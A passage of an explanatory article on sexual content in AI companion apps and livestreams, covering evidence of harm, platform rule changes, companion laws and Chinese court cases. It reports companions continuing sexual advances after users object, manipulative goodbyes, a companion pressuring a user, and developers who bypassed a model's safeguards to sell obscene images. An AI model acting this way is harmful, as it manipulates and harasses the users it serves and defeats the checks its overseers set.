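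*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that a small group of Character.AI users on Reddit objected to how readily characters turned a conversation sexual, but frustration at too little sexual content was much more common. Character.AI had restricted such content, which gave people who wanted more of it a reason to post. With users this divided, any single level of flirtation will annoy many of them.

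Sexual use can also become compulsive. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes three types of addiction in posts by people who described being hooked on chatbots: escapist role-play, where people lose themselves in a story; attachment to a "pseudosocial companion"; and "epistemic rabbit holes" of endless questions. People described compulsive sexual use in 23 posts, but the study didn't make this a fourth type because those posts had no strong link to any one of the three.

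People who called themselves addicted in their posts were drawn by getting exactly the content they wanted whenever they wanted it, and some by feeling desired. But their posts can't show how many users develop a problem, or whether the chatbot caused it.

### Which harms have causal evidence

Sexual content, attachment, overspending and the exposure of minors are separate harms, and an app can cause one without the others. The evidence for them differs a great deal.

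Sexual advances that continue after a user has told the companion to stop are a harm in themselves, and the reviews collected by Namvarpour and colleagues establish that this happens. Nobody has shown a lasting effect on the people who receive these unwanted messages, or on adults who seek out erotic role-play and enjoy it. A trial could randomly switch the erotic setting on or off for consenting adults who already use it, then compare their sleep, relationships and spending. None of the trials described here did anything like this, so there is no causal evidence either way.

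The best causal evidence is on attachment. Kirk and colleagues showed that a warmer manner in an AI makes people sadder to stop using it and keener to have an AI companion in future. Whether that counts as harm depends on its effects. People get attached to novels and football clubs too, and in this trial the attachment didn't measurably worsen the average person's health. The serious cases come from interviews and lawsuits. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that her companion accused her of being unfaithful and repeatedly made her explain herself. Her account shows what a bad relationship with an AI can be like, but a trial with 2,000 ordinary adults and a well-behaved chatbot is unlikely to produce a case like hers.

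There is also causal evidence that manipulative goodbyes have a narrower effect, making people stay a little longer than they meant to. The idea that this leads to dependence is a guess.

There is almost no evidence on overspending, and none of these trials measured what people paid. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens and has it express pleasure when the user buys something for it. Replika's developer could quickly test whether this raises spending by showing half its users a plain screen. Higher spending wouldn't prove harm, though, since an adult may think the money well spent. To show harm, researchers would need payment records and later answers about regret. They would also need to look at the biggest spenders separately, because if one user in 50 spent $500 a month and regretted it, the average bill would rise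 by only $10.

Trials can help least with minors, because no one could ethically assign a child to a sexual chatbot. Test accounts and chat logs show that minors are exposed to sexual chat, but they don't measure its effects, and results from adults may not carry over to a 14-year-old with little experience of relationships. The case for keeping sexual chatbots away from children doesn't depend on how large the measured effect is, just as the case against adults talking to children sexually doesn't. But an estimate would help in deciding how to treat romantic or emotional chat that isn't sexual. The best chance to get one is when companies change their rules, because researchers can then compare the same teenagers before and after they lose access.

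## What happened when sexual content was restricted

Rule changes are useful evidence because the people they affect didn't choose the timing. Streamers would have little reason to resist a ban on suggestive streams if those streams earned no more than others, and few companion users would object to losing erotic role-play if it mattered little to them. But companies and regulators rarely change only one thing at a time, and they publish far more about penalties than about how income changed.

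### China's campaigns against group streams

In a group stream, or *tuanbo*, several performers dance or compete on camera while viewers send gifts to back their favourites. According to official figures in Sixth Tone's *From “Wet Bodies” to Moaning*, about 8,000 such rooms went live in China each day in 2025, over 20% more than in 2024, with expected revenue above 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion). The format grew while the rules kept tightening, an official effort that Caixin's *China Launches Campaign to Clean Up Livestream Tipping* (2025) traces back to 2022.

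| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Regulators told platforms to remove leaderboards of top senders and not to rank streamers by gifts alone |
| July 2025 | Douyin banned revealing outfits and excessive beauty filters in group streams |
| October 2025 | The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against abuses of tipping |
| November 2025 | The regulator barred vulgar content, forfeits and voting games that solicit gifts |
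| April 2026 | New rules on tipping took aim at payments and spending displays |
| July 2026 | The regulator began a two-month campaign against group streams alone |

In December 2025 the regulator announced that it had shut down more than 73,000 stream rooms and 24,000 accounts and had seen notable improvements, according to Jiang (2025), *China targets vulgar, deceptive livestreaming practices*. Seven months later it began another campaign. Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批违规网络娱乐团播账号* (2026) describes familiar conduct by some of the 1,840 accounts penalised by early August: revealing clothes, suggestive dance moves and humiliating forfeits. By August 24 the totals had reached 2,200 accounts and 7,200 rooms, and the regulator said vulgar content had fallen sharply, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入推进网络娱乐团播乱象整治工作* (2026). The regulator was judging its own campaign and gave no figure for the share of streams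 that were vulgar before or after it.

Penalty counts are a poor substitute for that figure. Douyin alone acted against 320,000 vulgar group-stream rooms in 2025, according to Xinhua's *“流量密码”触碰红线 团播乱象污染网络空间* (2026). At 8,000 rooms a day across all platforms, that equals about 11% of the year's daily sessions, although one room can break the rules many times. Yet Sixth Tone reports that Douyin penalised only about 1,200 group-stream accounts for vulgar content in the year to September. Xinhua's figure probably includes brief interruptions, while Sixth Tone's probably covers only heavier sanctions.

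Some streamers seem to have adapted. The August list includes streams that used dim lighting to create a sexual mood and hosts who used code phrases such as "unlock benefits". Regulators chose these examples, so they can't show that the tactics are new or common, but streamers who want to stay just within the rules would try tactics like these.

Income would be a better test. DoNews' *直播*, a running list of industry headlines, reports that Douyu's streaming revenue fell 18.5% in the first quarter of 2026, after the autumn campaign. But Douyu is mainly a gaming platform, and its viewers may have left for other reasons.

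Xinhua's *千笔楼丨“豪掷千金”的违规打赏，为何屡禁不止？* (2026) offers an explanation for the recurring abuses. Some platforms still use gift totals to decide rankings, recommendations and traffic, four years after the order that banned ranking by gifts alone. That order left platforms free to use gifts alongside other signals. Platforms also earn money from a vulgar stream until they shut it down.

### Twitch moves the line

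In the spring of 2021, streamers wearing swimwear in inflatable pools became prominent in Twitch's section for general chat. On May 18 Amouranth, who later sold a chatbot of herself, said that Twitch had stopped running adverts on her channel without warning. Three days later Twitch gave these streams their own category, "Pools, Hot Tubs, and Beaches". It explained that being sexy wasn't against its rules, but that advertisers could avoid whole categories and flag individual channels.

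A hot-tub streamer could therefore lose advertising income but keep her subscriptions and donations. Anciones-Anguita and Checa-Romero still found plenty of popular clips in the category 16 months later, so the format evidently still brought in enough money or attention to keep streamers using it. Without Twitch's earnings figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change made such streams less profitable or just easier to find.

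The rule changes of 2023 and 2024 came closer together. Late in 2023, a few streamers framed the camera so that they appeared to be topless without showing anything forbidden. On December 13, Twitch loosened its rules to allow drawn or animated nudity, among other things, on streams with a warning label. Two days later, it stopped allowing artistic nudity. Its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said some streamers had gone beyond even the looser rules, and AI made it hard to tell digital art from photographs. In January 2024, Twitch banned streamers from implying that they were naked. In March, after some streamers had projected video games onto their bodies, it banned streams that focus on clothed intimate body parts.

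This sequence is the best support for the prediction that suggestive streams gather near the enforced limit and move when it moves. Within days or weeks of each change, somebody was doing something the new wording didn't prohibit. But a few streamers were enough to set off each round, so the episode can't show how most streamers responded.

### Replika's users lose a partner

In early February 2023, Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data because the app had no real age checks and posed risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. The two events were so close together that it is hard to say how much the regulator influenced Luka's decision. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

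Many users were distraught. They wrote that their companion had become cold overnight, and the moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used the removal as a natural experiment and found that users saw the updated companion as a different individual, and that those who did were more likely to mourn the old one and think less of the new one. In related surveys, active users of AI companions said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

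In late March, Luka gave the old version back to people who had joined before February 1. Newer users did not get it.

People who post on Reddit after a loss aren't typical users. The episode also doesn't show how much users valued the erotica itself, because an abrupt change in a partner's personality could hurt even if the old personality had never been sexual. Luka restored the feature only to people who had lost something, which fits this reading. The complaints of sexual harassment that Namvarpour and colleagues counted in app reviews fell sharply after the update. A setting that each user controlled might have spared people the harassment without causing the grief.

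### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". The company planned to launch it that December, then in the first quarter of 2026, and in March shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several objections:

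- Engineers struggled to get explicit material out of models that they had trained to avoid it, and training data with sexual content also led the models to produce illegal scenarios.
- Advisers warned of unhealthy attachments, and some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".
- The system that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.

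That error rate would affect more minors on a service of ChatGPT's size than on a small app. If ChatGPT had 10 million users under 18 and the system misjudged one in ten, it would treat a million minors as adults. OpenAI could reduce that number by requiring stronger proof of age, but it would then have to turn away more adults or collect their documents.

The investors' objection closely matches the profit argument. Erotica would have added little to a business valued at $300 billion, and OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. xAI, which had less to lose, made the opposite choice. But it is unclear which reason decided the matter, because the objections came at the same time and Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) notes that OpenAI had earlier attributed the delay to higher priorities.

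OpenAI said it would research the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on an adult mode for ChatGPT. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and the existing limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

In August OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that has tighter limits on sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) calls this an admission that the company knowingly serves adults harmful features that it could switch off. The release does show that OpenAI can restrict these features, but a feature can be unsuitable for a 13-year-old and fine for an adult. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense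 Media judged even the teenage version an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas.

### Character.AI's limits and its bankruptcy

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit them to two hours of it a day until then. The company was already fighting the families' lawsuits, and American regulators had begun asking companion companies about children's safety. Less than a year later it filed for bankruptcy.

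The available figures don't support the conclusion that losing its teenage users ruined Character.AI, although the order of events suggests it. The company said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users. If they had brought in a tenth of its roughly $30 million in annual revenue, losing them all would have cost about $250,000 a month, at a time when the company was losing $8 million a month. Even if the true share of minors was twice as high because some had given a false age, the lost revenue would be small by comparison.

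The restriction could have hurt the company in other ways, since teenagers may have made characters that adults liked and age checks may have annoyed paying users. It could also have saved money by preventing further lawsuits. The legal trouble probably contributed to both the restriction and the bankruptcy, so the two would look connected even if neither affected the other.

### What companion laws require

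California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

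SB 243 doesn't restrict erotic role-play between adults and chatbots. Its duties towards minors depend on whether the company knows a user is a minor, which gives a careless company some reason not to find out. An early draft also restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed those restrictions before the bill passed.

The European Union has no law specifically about AI companions, but its AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay and delays them by a minute would probably not meet that test, but one that pressed a lonely user into debt might. The EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive interfaces on online platforms, but it covers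 services that spread users' content to the public, so it applies more clearly to a marketplace for user-made characters than to a private chat.

China has gone furthest in regulating AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises its measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026. Companies may not offer virtual partners to minors or pornographic content to anyone. They also may not foster emotional dependence, and they must end a conversation promptly when the user asks to leave. The last requirement covers the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps.

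Fines for companion companies are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has been harmed. Beijing's regulator fined Kuaishou almost 600 times that amount in February 2026 for responding slowly when obscene videos flooded its live streams, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). A companion company has more to fear from an order to close its service, or from being kept out of app stores, which must check that it has completed a safety assessment before they list its app.

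### Two sexual chatbots in Chinese courts

Criminal law is a much bigger threat to Chinese developers. On December 3, 2026, a Shanghai court upheld sentences of four years and 18 months for two people behind the companion app Alien Chat, but changed the offence from making obscene material for profit to making and distributing it.

The Yangtse Evening News reports that Alien Chat had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $500,000). Examiners sampled the chats of 150 paying users and found obscene passages in those of 141, though only about 29% of the 12,495 passages in the sample were obscene.

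This doesn't establish that sexual content led them to pay, because the examiners didn't sample users who paid nothing. If those users had just as many sexual chats, the content wouldn't explain who subscribed. The developers also ranked popular characters and rewarded the people who wrote them, so the app had the elements of the ranking loop.

A court in Yuyao jailed six people over another chatbot, for terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. According to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), they had altered a general model's instructions to bypass its safeguards. Users paid to chat with a character, then spent points on images. The defence pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users acted within a framework the developers had built, and that the developers had real control over the output.

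The business earned only $24,000 from more than 370,000 images and the accompanying chats, or under seven cents an image. Demand for free or nearly free images doesn't prove that the market is profitable. These convictions were based on China's general ban on pornography, so they don't establish whether the chatbots harmed anyone.

### Advertisers, app stores and payment firms

App stores and card companies can determine whether sexual content is profitable. Apple and Google keep overtly pornographic apps out of their stores, which pushes explicit services onto the web. There they lose the stores' customers but avoid the stores' fees. Card companies can cut off a service's income altogether. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, announced a ban on explicit material and blamed pressure from banks. It dropped the plan six days later, after saying it had secured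 the banks' support. In May 2025 the AI image site Civitai lost its card processor over explicit content.

These firms have more influence than most regulators because they act before any trial and can affect a company's whole income. Their restrictions are also blunt, since a bank that fears scandal has no reason to distinguish a consenting adult's role-play from an unwanted advance. People who lose income or a service usually can't appeal.

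### Which measures change what pays

A ban on vulgar dancing leaves in place the viewer gifts that reward it and relies on moderators to catch offenders. Other measures change the gift payments, or at least how long an offender is unable to receive them.

| Measure | What it forbids | What it does to income |
|---|---|---|
| China's November 2025 rules on group streams | Vulgar acts that solicit gifts | Lowers it only for those who get caught |
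| China's April 2026 tipping rules | Tipping by children under 8; showing a user's spending without consent | Stops offenders' gifts for longer and weakens competition between senders |
| Bilibili's 2026 change to group streams | Nothing sexual | Removes the multipliers that made some gifts count extra |
| Twitch's hot-tub category | Nothing | Lets advertisers leave, but not subscriptions or donations |
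| California's SB 243 | Some sexual content for minors | Adds the risk of damages |
| China's companion rules | Pornography; virtual partners for minors | Lets parents limit a child's spending |

Under the April 2026 rules, a platform that mutes an account must also suspend gifts to it for two to three times as long (Jiang, 2026, *China's cyberspace regulator imposes new rules on livestream tipping services*). Suppose a streamer earns 1,000 yuan a day, or 1,250 if she is more suggestive, and moderators mute her for a week whenever they catch her. If she loses only that week's ordinary income, being suggestive earns her more as long as they catch her less than once every 28 days of streaming. If she loses two to three weeks of gifts, it earns her more only if they catch her less than once every 56 to 84 days.

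Douyin is using this kind of penalty widely. Ziniu News's *抖音举办团播机构沟通会，倡议各方共建清朗直播生态* (2026) reports about 30,000 sanctions in 2026 that blocked withdrawals or switched off gifts. The July campaign also targeted payment design. Its notice, published in CCTV News's *剑指违规PK刺激打赏等6类问题 中央网信办整治网络娱乐团播乱象* (2026), covers gift multipliers, live displays of a performer's takings, and rules that reward big spenders with vulgar "exclusive interaction" or emotional "deep companionship". It is too early to say whether this works better than a ban, because the regulator pursued vulgar content and payment design in the same two months.

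Companion apps tie spending to closeness in much the same way as that last item, through relationship levels that unlock intimacy and blurred pictures that lead to a payment screen. Neither SB 243 nor the Chinese companion rules bans these features by name, although the Chinese rules do forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. In their 2025 guidance on video games, European consumer authorities ask companies to show what in-game currency costs in real money and not to make players buy more of it than they need. The same principles would fit the tokens in companion apps.

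### Adult choice and limits

There is a strong case for letting adults have sexual content they ask for. Nobody has shown that erotic role-play harms consenting adults on average, and Replika's update shows that taking it away can hurt them. A ban can also send people to smaller, less scrutinised companies, which The Next Web says already serve this market. Streamers lose income when moderators act on hostile or careless reports. Age checks may also require adults to show identity documents to a company that stores their sexual conversations.

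Those who want limits on sexual content can point out that no age check reliably keeps children out, and that some adults are shown it without asking. They can also argue that people don't always choose freely inside an app. A user who has spent months with a companion that asks for affection, and then offers more of it for tokens, chooses less freely than someone who buys an erotic novel. The grief over Replika also supports the case for limits, because it shows how much power a company gains once people love its product.

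Most of this disagreement is about what sexual content adults should be allowed, but there is stronger evidence of a problem in how companies sell it. An erotic mode that adults turn on themselves, at a flat price and without sexual messages urging them to pay, would respect their choices and remove much of companies' reason to push sexual content on everyone else. Keeping children out would still depend on imperfect age checks, and errors matter more when the chatbot is explicit.
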